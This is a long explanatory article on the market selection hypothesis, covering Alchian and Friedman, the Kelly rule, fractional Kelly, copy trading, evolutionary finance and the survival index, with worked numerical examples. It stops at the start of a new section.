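# The market selection hypothesis: do markets eliminate inaccurate or cautious traders?

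## What the market selection hypothesis claims

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with accurate beliefs until the others have no influence on the market. A trader who misjudges how likely an event is will buy at bad prices, lose money on average to traders who judge better, and have less to trade with afterwards. This process doesn't require any trader to learn or change his mind.

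Economists took an interest in the idea because many of their models assume that people know the true odds and that firms maximize profit, which is often untrue. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) list three ways to defend such models. Individual mistakes might cancel out in total supply and demand. People might learn over time to behave as the models assume. Or markets might favor those who behave as if they were rational, however they actually reason. The last defense is the selection argument. Blume and Easley (2008) say in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that they coined its name by analogy with natural selection. They also warn that the analogy is limited, because wealth moves between traders but nothing in a market corresponds to a gene.

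### From firms to traders

The argument started with firms. Critics of the standard theory objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to calculate a profit-maximizing plan. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, agreed and added that under uncertainty each action has a range of possible outcomes. Because these ranges overlap, no one can follow the rule "take the action with the highest profit." He thought economists could still predict a good deal, and explained why with an example. Travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. Eventually the only travelers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might think they had planned well. If the gasoline is moved to another road, a different group gets through, even though no traveler has changed his route.

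On this view, firms are like the travelers. Alchian wrote, "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." How a firm earned those profits, by reasoning or luck, does not matter. Suppose wages rise and every businessman reports that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor per unit of capital now have lower costs than the others and a better chance of surviving, so the average surviving firm uses less labor, as textbook theory predicts.

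Alchian argued that luck can keep a firm alive. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back level with his opponent. By Alchian's count, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's long life therefore proves little about its quality unless we know how many firms started out. He added that the more uncertain the world, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to people who carefully gather facts, an early hint that selection may not favor caution.

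Stephen Enke made the stronger claim in 1951. He argued that where firms actively compete, only those close to the best possible position will earn enough to survive, so economists can predict "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits". Alchian had already called perfect competition, which this step assumes, very implausible. Milton Friedman nevertheless gave the strong version its best-known form in 1953. He argued that whatever drives a business, whether habit or chance, it gains resources when its behavior happens to match informed maximization and loses them when it does not. Economists may therefore accept profit maximization because it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival". Later work often cites both passages, and Blume and Easley quote them at length.

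Friedman applied similar reasoning to currency speculators. The blog post *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3* summarizes his argument that speculators who sell a currency when it is cheap and buy when it is expensive will lose money in the long run and soon look for other work, which leaves the market to those who push the exchange rate toward its fundamental value. Paul Cootner made the selection argument for stocks in 1964. Traders hold many different forecasts, and if some group consistently forecast better than average, "they would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", which would pull the price closer to the true value.

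Fama (1965), in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, is often cited beside Cootner, though his argument relies on selection only indirectly. Fama imagined a market in which one person's unjustified optimism attracts others, so that prices rise far above what the shares are worth. Sophisticated traders who notice this have a reason to sell, or to sell short (sell borrowed shares and buy them back later), and if there are enough of them the bubble never gets going. Fama thought the size of their resources mattered more than their number, and that one well-informed, well-funded specialist per stock might be enough. His argument leaves open where the funds come from. Cootner's account explains this, since good forecasters grow rich by forecasting well.

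### Two claims that can come apart

These passages conflate the claim that mistaken traders lose their wealth with the claim that prices then reflect only accurate beliefs. The second claim does not follow from the first without further conditions, and a small example shows how it can fail.

An Arrow security, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, pays one unit if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow is an example. If traders can also buy a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry, and the weather is the only uncertainty, the market is complete, meaning traders can bet on or insure against every future event. It would be incomplete if a flood could also destroy a trader's house and nobody sold a ticket on floods. Completeness matters because an accurate trader can win money from a mistaken one only through a contract whose value they disagree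 about.

Suppose Ann believes that rain has a 60% chance each day and Ben believes 30%, while the true chance is 50%. Each starts with $500. A trader's wealth share is his wealth divided by all traders' wealth, so each starts with a share of one half. In the simplest model that Blume and Easley analyze, traders save the same fraction of their wealth and divide it between the tickets according to their beliefs. The price of a ticket then equals the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by wealth share, so the rain ticket starts at 45 cents. Ann's belief is closer to the truth than Ben's, so over many days she takes nearly all his money, and the price rises to 60 cents. The market has eliminated the worse forecaster, as the first claim requires, but the price has moved from 5 cents below its correct value to 10 cents above it.

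Alchian had already recognized that this problem arises because selection works only among the types that are present. He wrote, "What really counts is the various actions actually tried," and compared selection to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. If a third trader had believed in the true 50%, he would have ended up with the money in the long run, and the price would have come to reflect his belief. Friedman's argument needs such a trader to exist, but the selection process itself does not create one.

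Tjalling Koopmans raised a deeper objection in 1957. If natural selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, he wrote, "then we should postulate that basis itself" and derive its implications. This is difficult because prices change as money moves between firms, and a rule that was the most profitable at the old prices may not be at the new ones. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who modeled firms that grow out of their own earnings, acknowledged this problem in 1982. Blume and Easley analyzed it in a 2002 model and concluded that Koopmans's concern was justified. In their model, only profit maximizers remain if the selection process settles, but it may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

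Friedman's argument that speculators steady exchange rates has a similar weakness. In one model in Ljungqvist's *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, speculators do steady the rate, because shocks to the money supply are temporary. In a second model, shocks to money growth persist, and speculators make the rate more volatile by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones.

### Why average return does not decide who gets rich

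In the literature, a trader "vanishes" if his wealth share goes to zero in the long run and "survives" otherwise, so the first claim is that mistaken traders vanish. If Ben's share halves every year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, he vanishes, even though his share never reaches zero. A trader whose share keeps swinging between 2% and 40% survives.

Which traders survive depends on the growth rate of their wealth, which is the average change per period in the logarithm of wealth. This differs from the average return, and the two can even have opposite signs. For example, suppose a bet raises the stake by 50% or cuts it by 40%, with equal chances. The average return is +5% a round. But if a bettor stakes his whole wealth every time, one win and one loss multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so he loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round. After 100 rounds with 50 wins, $1,000 has become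 about $5. The average over all possible histories is about $131,500, but it comes from a few histories with unusually many wins, which a single bettor will almost certainly not experience.

The same bet is worth taking if the stake is small enough. A bettor who stakes a quarter of his wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win and by 0.9 after a loss, so his wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. No other fixed fraction does better. Staking more raises the average return but lowers long-run growth, and a bettor who stakes half his wealth or more has no long-run growth.

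Evidence that a trader earns a higher average return does not show that he will own the market. Blume and Easley make this criticism of several well-known results in finance, including models in which mistaken traders earn more than accurate ones by taking more risk.

### Error, caution and thrift

There are three quite different ways to grow more slowly than one could, and the words "irrational trader" blur them.

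The first is to hold mistaken beliefs. Suppose a bettor wants the highest possible growth but thinks the bet above wins 70% of the time. Given that belief, he should stake everything he has, and he will lose about 5% a round even though his rule is sensible.

Even a bettor who knows the odds grows more slowly if he is more cautious than the growth-maximizing level. Suppose he stakes only 5% of his wealth because he dislikes large swings. His wealth then grows by about 0.2% a round, when it could have grown by 0.6%. Economists call this dislike risk aversion and measure it by how much expected return a person gives up to avoid risk. Consider someone whose entire wealth will be either $50 or $150 with equal chances, or $100 on average. A log investor, whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, has a relative risk aversion of 1 and would accept about $87 for certain instead of this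 gamble. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 3 would accept about $67.

The remaining way is to save too little. A trader's discount factor, or patience, is the weight he gives to next period's consumption relative to today's. With a factor of 0.99, the same satisfaction counts for 1% less if it comes one period later. In Blume and Easley's model, a log investor with that discount factor spends 1% of his wealth every period and reinvests the rest. Even if he has the right beliefs and stakes the right amount in the bet above, his wealth shrinks by about 0.4% a round, because he spends more than he earns.

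Only the first of these people has made a mistake about the world. The cautious bettor and the spender may want something other than maximum growth and be choosing well given what they want. Economists call a person rational if his choices are consistent with some set of beliefs and preferences, even if the beliefs are false. Blume and Easley point out that rational traders can have investment rules that make their wealth grow too slowly, and that traders whose rules no rational person would choose can drive them out. So the claim that markets select for rational traders is separate from the claim that they select for accurate ones, and either could be true without the other. How much caution slows the growth of a trader's wealth also depends on whom he trades with and what contracts exist, because odds in a real market respond to everyone's bets, unlike the fixed odds in the example.

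### Shrinking and going broke

Papers in this literature define survival differently. If the cautious bettor, who stakes 5%, and the bettor who stakes 25% each start with $1,000, then after 1,000 rounds with 500 wins the cautious one has about $9,400 and the other about $498,000. The cautious bettor survives by the absolute standard, because his wealth is more than nine times what it was and will keep growing. He does not survive by the relative standard, because his share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to under 2% and is heading toward zero.

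Blume and Easley's 2008 survey formally uses an absolute test, in which a trader vanishes if his consumption goes to zero. In their setting this agrees with the relative test because total supply stays within fixed bounds, so a trader's consumption goes to zero exactly when his share of all consumption does. In an economy that keeps growing, the two tests can give different results. For firms, Alchian's condition for survival is positive profits, which is an absolute standard, although he thought that whether a firm met it depended on its position relative to its actual competitors. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* separates the two standards more sharply. A firm with market power can give up some profit in a way that harms its profit-maximizing rivals more than itself. This lowers its own chance of survival but leaves it more likely to survive than they are, which is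 a counterexample to Friedman's claim.

People now make the same kind of argument about businesses that use artificial intelligence (AI). A business that lets AI systems make decisions with little human review saves time and wages, while one that keeps costly review or limits what the AI may do gives up part of that saving to avoid bad outcomes. If competition works as Friedman described, the argument goes, the careful businesses will lose out until only the others remain. This claim is about caution, so it raises the same questions as the case of the cautious bettor. We need to know whether the careful business gives up growth or only average return, and whether it would fail or just have a smaller share of its market.

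## A repeated betting market: accurate, cautious and mistaken traders

The cautious bettor in the earlier example faced fixed odds, whereas market odds shift as money moves between traders. Blume and Easley published the simplest model with this feature in 1992. In each round one of several states occurs, with the same probabilities every time. Traders put their wealth into Arrow securities, one for each state, which pay out only if that state occurs, and carry the proceeds into the next round. They all save the same fraction of their wealth, so nobody gains an advantage by saving more, and none of them revises their beliefs about the probabilities.

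### How a round moves wealth

Ann and Ben again have $500 each. Based on their beliefs, Ann spends $300 on rain tickets and $200 on dry tickets, and Ben spends $150 on rain and $350 on dry. Together they put $450 on rain and $550 on dry. Nobody adds or withdraws money, so the winning tickets must pay out the whole $1,000 whatever the weather. Each winning ticket pays $1, so there are 1,000 rain tickets, which cost $450 in total, or 45 cents each. Blume (2011), in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, uses the same reasoning to show that any security's price is the wealth-weighted average of the fractions traders stake on it.

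On a wet day Ann's $300 has bought 667 tickets at 45 cents, so she ends with $667 and Ben with $333. On a dry day she ends with $364 and he with $636. For any trader and any state,

new wealth share = old wealth share × (fraction staked on the state that occurred ÷ price of that state's security).

Ann staked 0.60 of her wealth on rain at a price of 0.45, so rain multiplies her share of the market's wealth by 1.33. A trader gains share in a round if he staked a larger fraction of his wealth on the actual outcome than the wealth-weighted average across traders.

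This equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for updating the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, with Ann's wealth share in place of the probability that her forecast is the right one. So the price behaves like the forecast of someone who learns from experience, even though no trader's beliefs change. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, simulated this with 100 traders who started with equal wealth and had fixed beliefs chosen at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds, the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely.

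In their snapshot after 15 rounds, the event had happened 10 times, although its true chance was one half. The richest traders were those who believed the chance was about two thirds. Early results can therefore favor traders whose beliefs match a lucky run instead of the true chance.

### Belief error as lost growth

To find out who wins in the end, compare two traders. Both face the same price, so it cancels when we divide one share by the other. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.6 in every round. An accurate trader stakes 0.6 of his wealth on the event and 0.4 against it, while a mistaken trader bets as if the chance were 0.5. When the event happens, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the mistaken trader's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When it doesn't, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore changes on average by

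0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 = 0.1094 − 0.0893 = 0.0201

per round (with natural logarithms). The ratio doubles when these steps add up to log 2 = 0.693, which takes about 34 rounds. Seen from the other side, the mistaken trader's wealth halves relative to the accurate trader's every 34 rounds.

The number 0.0201 is the mistaken trader's belief error, or relative entropy. For a trader who stakes a on an event whose true chance is q, the definition is

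belief error = q × log(q/a) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − a)).

With more than two states there is one such term for each. The error is zero when a equals q and positive otherwise. If both traders are wrong, one staking a and the other b, the logarithm of a/b equals log(q/b) − log(q/a). The log of the first trader's wealth relative to the second's therefore changes each round, on average, by the second trader's belief error minus the first's. Over many rounds the actual average approaches this value, by the law of large numbers, so the share of wealth held by the trader with the larger error shrinks to zero, whatever prices do. When the true chance is 0.5, Ann's error is 0.0204 and Ben's is 0.0872, so her wealth relative to his doubles about every 10 days on average.

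Random variation can outweigh a drift this small for many rounds. In the example with a true chance of 0.6, the log ratio typically moves up or down by about 0.2 per round, ten times the drift. After 34 rounds, the mistaken trader still has about a one-in-four chance of being ahead. It takes about 390 rounds for that chance to fall to 2%.

A trader can also be compared with the price. His growth rate is the price's belief error minus his own, so his share grows in the long run only while his stakes are closer to the truth than the price is. The same error can therefore be harmless when the market is badly priced but ruinous when it is well priced.

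### The Kelly rule

A trader can't change the belief error of the price, so he maximizes his growth by reducing his own error to zero. He does this by staking on each state a fraction of his wealth equal to its probability, whatever the prices are. John Kelly worked out the growth-maximizing bet in 1956 for a gambler facing fixed odds, and in this market his rule amounts to staking wealth in proportion to one's beliefs.

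A good bettor can ignore the odds when he divides his wealth because part of his stake isn't a bet. At a price of 0.5, the accurate trader stakes 0.6 of his wealth on the event and 0.4 against it. The 0.4 on each side buys equal numbers of both securities, a riskless bundle that costs 0.8 of his wealth and pays back exactly 0.8 whatever happens. Only the remaining 0.2 is at risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues write the same rule as the fraction of wealth to risk, (belief − price)/(1 − price), which here is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. At a price of 0.6 that fraction is zero, and the Kelly trader holds only the bundle.

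No other rule has a higher growth rate. Blume proves this using the ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly trader's. In the example, the mistaken trader's ratio is multiplied by 0.5/0.6 with probability 0.6 and by 0.5/0.4 with probability 0.4. The average multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the probabilities cancel in the same way for any stakes and any prices. So the ratio, averaged over all possible histories, never rises above its starting value. If the two traders start with equal wealth, the chance that the rival is more than 100 times as rich on any given date is at most 1%, since otherwise the average would be above 1. Blume tightens this bound round by round until it rules out any lasting advantage in growth.

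Blume also shows that a log investor who believes the wrong probabilities loses at most his belief error, whatever assets he can trade. With Arrow securities he loses exactly that much, because he can bet on each state and so acts on every mistake. With fewer assets he may lose less, since he can't always act on a false belief.

### Betting half as much

Suppose a cautious trader knows that the true chance is 0.6 but keeps half his wealth in the riskless bundle and follows the Kelly rule with the rest. At a price of p, the money in the bundle is split between the two securities in the proportions p and 1 − p, so the share of his total wealth that he stakes is halfway between the price and the true chance. Gamblers call this half Kelly. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove the general version, in which a trader who risks a fraction λ of the Kelly amount bets exactly like a full Kelly trader whose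 belief is λ times the cautious trader's belief plus (1 − λ) times the price. A rational investor with a relative risk aversion of 2 does almost the same thing. If he believes the chance is 0.6 and the price is 0.5, he stakes 0.5505 of his wealth, compared with 0.55 under half Kelly.

What happens to the half-cautious trader depends on whether the mistaken money runs out.

Suppose first that the market is closed and that three traders start with equal wealth: a Kelly trader, a half-cautious trader and a mistaken trader who bets 0.5. The price is then 0.56. As the mistaken trader loses his money, the price rises toward 0.6, and the half-cautious trader's stake rises with it. The growth he loses per round against the Kelly trader shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between the price and 0.6. At a price of 0.5 he loses 0.0051, but at 0.58, where he stakes 0.59, he loses only 0.0002. These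 losses shrink fast enough that their total is finite.

Once the mistaken trader has vanished, the half-cautious trader holds at least 43% of all wealth, in any history. He started with 33%, so his caution only reduces how much of the mistaken trader's money he gains. The bound follows from comparing his growth with the Kelly trader's. If a round multiplies the Kelly trader's wealth by x, it multiplies the half-cautious trader's by (1 + x)/2, which is never less than the square root of x. His total growth factor is therefore at least the square root of the Kelly trader's. The two growth factors must also add up to 3, because each trader started with a third of the wealth and the two now own all of it. The smallest growth factor that meets both conditions is about 1.30, which gives him 43% of the total.

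Now suppose that new mistaken traders keep arriving, with enough money to hold the price at 0.5. Accurate traders can then keep profiting from the mispricing, so the gap between the two accurate traders persists. The table below shows what each type of trader can expect at that price.

| Trader | Stake on the event | Wealth after a win / a loss | Average return per round | Growth rate per round | Long-run result |
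|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 0.60 | × 1.2 / × 0.8 | +4% | +0.0201 | doubles in 34 rounds |
| Half-cautious | 0.55 | × 1.1 / × 0.9 | +2% | +0.0150 | doubles in 46 rounds |
| Mistaken, believes 0.5 | 0.50 | × 1 / × 1 | 0% | 0 | stays level |
| Mistaken, believes 0.7 | 0.70 | × 1.4 / × 0.6 | +8% | −0.0024 | halves in 283 rounds |

The half-cautious trader keeps about three quarters of the Kelly growth rate for half the risk. His growth rate is lower by 0.0051 per round, so his wealth relative to the Kelly trader's halves in about 136 rounds. By then the Kelly trader's fortune has typically grown about 15-fold and his own about 8-fold, so he is failing the relative test of survival while becoming much richer. Luck obscures the difference even more than in the earlier comparison, and it takes about 1,550 rounds for the chance that he is still ahead of the Kelly trader to fall to 2%. This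 case also needs a great deal of money from mistaken traders, because the inflow has to keep pace with a Kelly trader who doubles his wealth every 34 rounds.

The trader who believes 0.7 has the highest average return in the table but is the only one who loses money in the long run, because he bets twice the Kelly amount. As a rule of thumb, a bettor who risks λ times the Kelly amount grows at about 2λ − λ² of the maximum rate, so half Kelly gives about three quarters of the maximum and double Kelly gives about zero. Betting less than the Kelly amount therefore slows a trader's growth without making it negative, but betting too much can make him lose money.

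That asymmetry is one reason practitioners use fractional Kelly. If the man who believes 0.7 had kept half his wealth in the bundle at a price of 0.5, he would have staked 0.6 of it, exactly the right amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues give another justification, which doesn't depend on dislike of risk. Suppose a trader has formed his belief from some number of past trials and thinks the market price reflects an equal number of other trials. By Bayes' rule, he should then move his belief halfway to the price, which is equivalent to half Kelly.

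Selection slows down when every trader is cautious. If the mistaken trader who believes 0.5 also bets half Kelly, then near the correct price he bets as if he believed 0.55, and his wealth relative to an accurate trader's takes 136 rounds to halve instead of 34. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who all bet a fifth of the Kelly amount. After 150 rounds, wealth was spread much more evenly among them than among full Kelly traders. The price also put too much weight on recent outcomes. It kept swinging instead of settling at the true chance of 0.5, and the best fit was an average of past outcomes in which each round counted 4% less than the one after it.

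### Copying the price or copying the leader

The most cautious trader holds only the riskless bundle, and so bets as if market prices were the true probabilities. In the betting market, this multiplies his share of wealth each round by the price divided by itself, or 1, so he keeps his starting share forever, even if he knows nothing about how likely each outcome is.

Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, studies this "follow the market" strategy among traders who also choose how much to save. If they are all log investors, the follower still survives and never dominates. With other preferences, the result can go either way when none of the other traders ever comes to dominate the rest, for example because one believes 1/3 and another 2/3 while the truth is 1/2. Each of these traders thinks the market is mispricing something. If they are less risk averse than a log investor,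 they save more to exploit the apparent bargains. The follower sees no bargains, saves less and vanishes. If they are all more risk averse than a log investor, they save less than the follower, who ends up owning the market. In both cases the follower has no better information than anyone else, and he gains or loses because of how much he saves.

Massari contrasts this with copying the most successful trader, a service that a growing number of internet brokers offer. Copying works if one trader stays in the lead. But suppose one trader believes the event has probability 1/3, another believes 2/3, and the event happens only in odd rounds. After each odd round the trader who believes 2/3 is ahead, so the copier adopts 2/3 for the next round, when the event doesn't happen. The two traders are then level again, and the copier splits his wealth evenly between the two outcomes. Over two rounds,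 his stakes on what happened multiply to 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while those of each trader he copies multiply to 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. His wealth relative to theirs therefore falls by a quarter every two rounds, to less than 6% of its starting level after 20 rounds.

This alternating pattern is artificial, but Massari proves that the copier also vanishes when the event is a fair coin toss, because the lead changes infinitely often and he always switches too late. The model has no transaction costs. The copier infinitely often overtakes whichever of the two traders is behind, so comparing him with one rival at a time would not reveal that he will vanish.

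### When the accurate trader is not a log investor

Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that if one trader's rule always gives the highest growth rate of wealth share, he eventually owns everything and prices reflect his beliefs alone. A log investor with correct beliefs who saves at least as much as anyone else has such a rule. Rational traders with other preferences have no such guarantee. Bottazzi and Dindo (2014) report in *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules* that in some of Blume and Easley's examples even the best-informed trader's wealth share falls to zero.

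In the betting market, a trader who knows the odds and is more risk averse than a log investor survives. He always bets between the price and the truth, as the half-cautious trader does. He is therefore never further from the truth than the price is, so the logarithm of his share never drifts downward. The logarithm can't rise forever either, because his share can't exceed 1. It settles at a finite level, which means his share doesn't shrink to zero.

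The accurate trader who is too bold has no such protection. Suppose he has a relative risk aversion of 1/3 and faces the mistaken trader who bets 0.5. If the mistaken trader owns nearly everything, the price is about 0.5, and the bold trader stakes 0.77 on an event that he correctly believes has a chance of 0.6. His belief error at that stake is 0.073 against the mistaken trader's 0.020, so his share shrinks by about 5% a round. If the bold trader owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.6, which matches his belief, so he stakes about 0.6 and the mistaken trader's share shrinks by about 2% a round. Either trader will therefore probably win if he starts out rich enough. Bottazzi and Dindo show that such multiple resting points are common when traders' stakes depend on prices, because a rule can do well at one price and badly at another.

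Accurate but cautious traders can be driven out when the market's total payout varies. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely and the securities pay out 20% more in total in a boom. An accurate investor with a relative risk aversion of 3 wants insurance against the slump, so he stakes less than half his wealth on the boom. His only rival always stakes 51% on the boom. The cautious investor stakes 47.6% on the boom when the rival owns nearly everything, and 41% when he owns nearly everything himself. The rival's stake is closer to the true probability of 50% at every split of wealth between them, so the cautious investor's share of total wealth shrinks toward zero. The decline is slow. Once the rival owns nearly everything, the cautious investor's wealth takes about 750 rounds to halve relative to the rival's.

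A less accurate rival, who always staked 55% on the boom, could not have eliminated the cautious investor. When the cautious investor was poor, the rival's prices would make the boom security expensive enough to offset the cautious investor's wish for insurance. The cautious investor would then stake 50.3% on the boom and regain wealth. The rival would also gain whenever he was the poor one, so both would survive, and prices would keep moving as wealth passed between them.

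Bottazzi and Dindo find that selection can also fail when traders base their stakes on past prices. A trader may have the smallest belief error at the price he would set if he held all the wealth, yet react so strongly to price changes that the price never reaches that level. Every small disturbance grows if his stake moves by more than one cent for each one-cent change in the last price.

### Investing by expected payoffs

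Most real assets pay something in many states, so a trader can't bet on one state at a time. In 2005 work on evolutionary finance that Blume and Easley describe, Rabah Amir, Igor Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens and Klaus Reiner Schenk-Hoppé looked for a rule that would survive in such markets. Their rule is to divide wealth among the assets in proportion to their expected relative payoffs, where an asset's relative payoff is its share of everything the market pays out.

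Suppose that with probability 0.6 asset A pays 3 and asset B pays 1, and that otherwise each pays 1. A's share of the total payout is 75% in the first case and 50% in the second, or 65% on average. The rule therefore always puts 65% of wealth in A and 35% in B. With Arrow securities, the rule reduces to betting a share of wealth on each state equal to the probability the trader assigns to it.

The rule is hard to beat because of the prices it creates. If its users own nearly everything, A costs 0.65 and B costs 0.35, and every asset earns the same average return as the market. A rival who puts all his money in A sees his share multiplied by 0.75/0.65 = 1.15 or by 0.50/0.65 = 0.77. These average out to exactly 1, but swings around an unchanged average reduce growth, so his growth rate is −0.019. Any other departure from the rule has a similar result. Amir and his colleagues proved that an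 investor who follows the rule drives out all others, provided that the others use simple rules that don't respond to prices, that everyone reinvests the same fraction, and that the others don't end up holding the market as a whole.

Chen (2024), in *Evolutionary Finance*, surveys later models that relax several of these assumptions. Rivals may use any strategy, including one that responds to the whole history of play, and betting one's beliefs still guarantees a share of wealth that stays above some positive floor. Versions of the rule also work when the chances of each state depend on the current one, and when the market includes a riskless asset like cash. In a market where rivals can sell short, an investor who never does so can still guarantee his survival. Chen also reports that, among rules that ignore the market's history, the surviving rule is essentially unique, since any other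 rule with the same guarantee must converge to it. The half-cautious trader's survival doesn't contradict this, because his rule depends on the price.

All of these results concern assets that live for one period. Shares are different because their owners can resell them, so an owner's return also depends on future prices. Nobody had yet proved that the rule would win with shares, so Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2004) tested it by simulation in *Survival of the Fittest on Wall Street*. They used dividends from companies in the Dow Jones index and let the competing strategies determine the prices. The rivals included standard textbook portfolios, equal division among all shares, and a portfolio that would have maximized growth if the traders had not affected prices.

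The expected-dividend rule took over the market in every simulation that included it. When all strategies started with equal wealth, it doubled its share after 8 periods but needed another 50 to double it again. When it started with only 0.1% of all wealth, it doubled its share in 4 periods and had ten times its initial share after 50. The growth-maximizing portfolio lost its advantage once trading affected prices, and textbook portfolios could do very poorly against equal division. Prices were simulated and every strategy kept fixed proportions, so the results don't show how fast the rule would gain on real investors. A real investor using the rule would also have to estimate expected dividends, which were known in the simulations.

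## Traders who consume and save: patience against accuracy

In the repeated betting market, every trader saved the same fraction of his wealth, so traders' wealth could diverge only because they divided their bets differently. Once people choose how much to consume, a trader who bets badly but saves a lot may end up richer than one who bets well. Alvaro Sandroni added this choice to a selection model in 2000, in which traders own shares in trees that yield uncertain harvests of fruit that can't be stored. As Blume and Easley summarize his result, if some traders have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, only traders with correct beliefs survive. Their own 2006 paper, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to every complete market in which the total supply of goods stays within fixed bounds. The result can fail when some contracts are missing.

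Traders' risk aversion has no effect on who survives in these models. The accurate investor with a relative risk aversion of 3, by contrast, lost his share of the market to a rival with slightly wrong stakes because he wanted insurance against a slump. The difference comes from how people plan their consumption.

### Selling the histories one does not expect

A history is a complete record of outcomes up to some date. In a complete market, a trader can buy a claim to consumption after any history. His wealth is limited, so he buys claims to consumption after the histories he thinks likely and pays for them by selling claims to consumption after the others.

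Over 1,000 rounds, an accurate trader expects the event, which has a true chance of 0.6 in each round, to happen about 600 times, while a mistaken trader who believes the chance is 0.5 expects about 500. The mistaken trader puts the chance of 600 or more at less than one in a billion, so he sells nearly everything he would have consumed after such a history, at a price he considers excellent. The accurate trader buys it and in return sells his consumption after histories with about 500 events, which he thinks are almost as unlikely. The actual history will almost certainly have about 600 events, so the accurate trader will end up with the goods.

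### The survival index

A trader's marginal utility is the extra satisfaction he gets from one more unit of consumption. The models assume that it rises without limit as his consumption approaches zero, so nobody plans to starve after a history he considers possible. His best plan then satisfies one condition for every history of t rounds:

(discount factor)^t × believed probability of the history × marginal utility = a constant × price of the history.

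The constant depends on his wealth and does not change over time. Two traders face the same prices, so the price cancels when we divide one trader's condition by the other's. What remains is the ratio of their marginal utilities, which depends only on their discount factors and on the probabilities they gave to the history that occurred. Over many rounds, the logarithm of that ratio changes on average by the difference between two numbers, one for each trader. In Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, this number is called the survival index:

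survival index = log(discount factor) − belief error.

If one trader has a lower index than another, the ratio of his marginal utility to the other's grows without limit. The other trader can't consume more than the total supply of goods, which is bounded, so his marginal utility can't fall below some fixed positive level. The first trader's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which means his consumption goes to zero. Only a trader with the highest index in the market can survive.

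Risk aversion enters only in the last step, where it determines how far consumption must fall to raise marginal utility by a given amount. When marginal utility doubles, a log investor's consumption halves, while that of an investor with a relative risk aversion of 3 falls by about 21%. Greater risk aversion therefore slows a trader's disappearance but does not change which trader vanishes.

Earlier, the accurate investor who wanted insurance lost his share because the model fixed his saving, so he could not save more to make up for the growth he lost by staking cautiously. When he can choose how much to save, he saves more on average, and his consumption keeps a steady relation to total supply. His rival, who always staked 51% on an even chance, behaves like a log investor with a belief error of 0.0002. If the two are equally patient and booms and slumps stay within fixed bounds, the rival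 now vanishes, although his consumption takes about 3,500 rounds to halve.

Patience can outweigh accuracy because the index adds the two together. For example, suppose an accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95 faces two more patient traders who misjudge an event whose true chance is 0.6.

| Trader | Discount factor | Belief error | Survival index | Against the accurate trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
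| Accurate, believes 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.0513 | |
| Patient, believes 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0099 | −0.0507 | outlasts him |
| Patient, believes 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.0201 | −0.0610 | vanishes |

The extra patience adds log(0.96/0.95) = 0.0105 a round to a trader's index, which outweighs an error of 0.0099 but not one of 0.0201. A patient trader with any belief between about 53% and 67% would have a higher index than the accurate trader. If the trader who believes 0.53 has the highest index in the market, Blume and Easley's result implies that the price of the event eventually settles at 0.53, even though another trader knew that the true probability was 0.6. This takes a long time. If both are log investors, the patient trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's doubles only about every 1,270 rounds, whereas that of the trader who believes 0.50 halves every 72 rounds.

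The size of the belief error that patience can offset depends on how often people bet. Discount factors apply to calendar time, while belief errors add up with every bet. Suppose the factors 0.95 and 0.96 are yearly but people bet on the event on 250 trading days a year. The patience gap is still 0.0105 a year, but the error from believing 0.53 now adds up to about 2.5 a year. The patient trader would outlast the accurate one only if their belief were within about half a percentage point of the true chance.

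Two traders can also tie for the highest index, for example when they are equally patient and one believes a fair coin lands heads with probability 1/3 and the other 2/3. Neither has a steady advantage, so their relative wealth wanders. Blume and Easley show that each repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to owning everything, and that prices swing with their wealth. A tie doesn't guarantee survival, though. With four or more possible outcomes per round, an accurate trader can have the same index as several slightly more patient but mistaken traders and still almost surely vanish, if their errors differ enough in direction. The deviations of the outcome counts from their expected values form a random walk in at least three dimensions, which eventually moves away from its starting point for good. Wherever it goes, the deviations favor some mistaken trader over the accurate one. An exact tie between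 traders with different patience would be a coincidence, so this case is of more theoretical than practical interest.

### Growth brings risk aversion back

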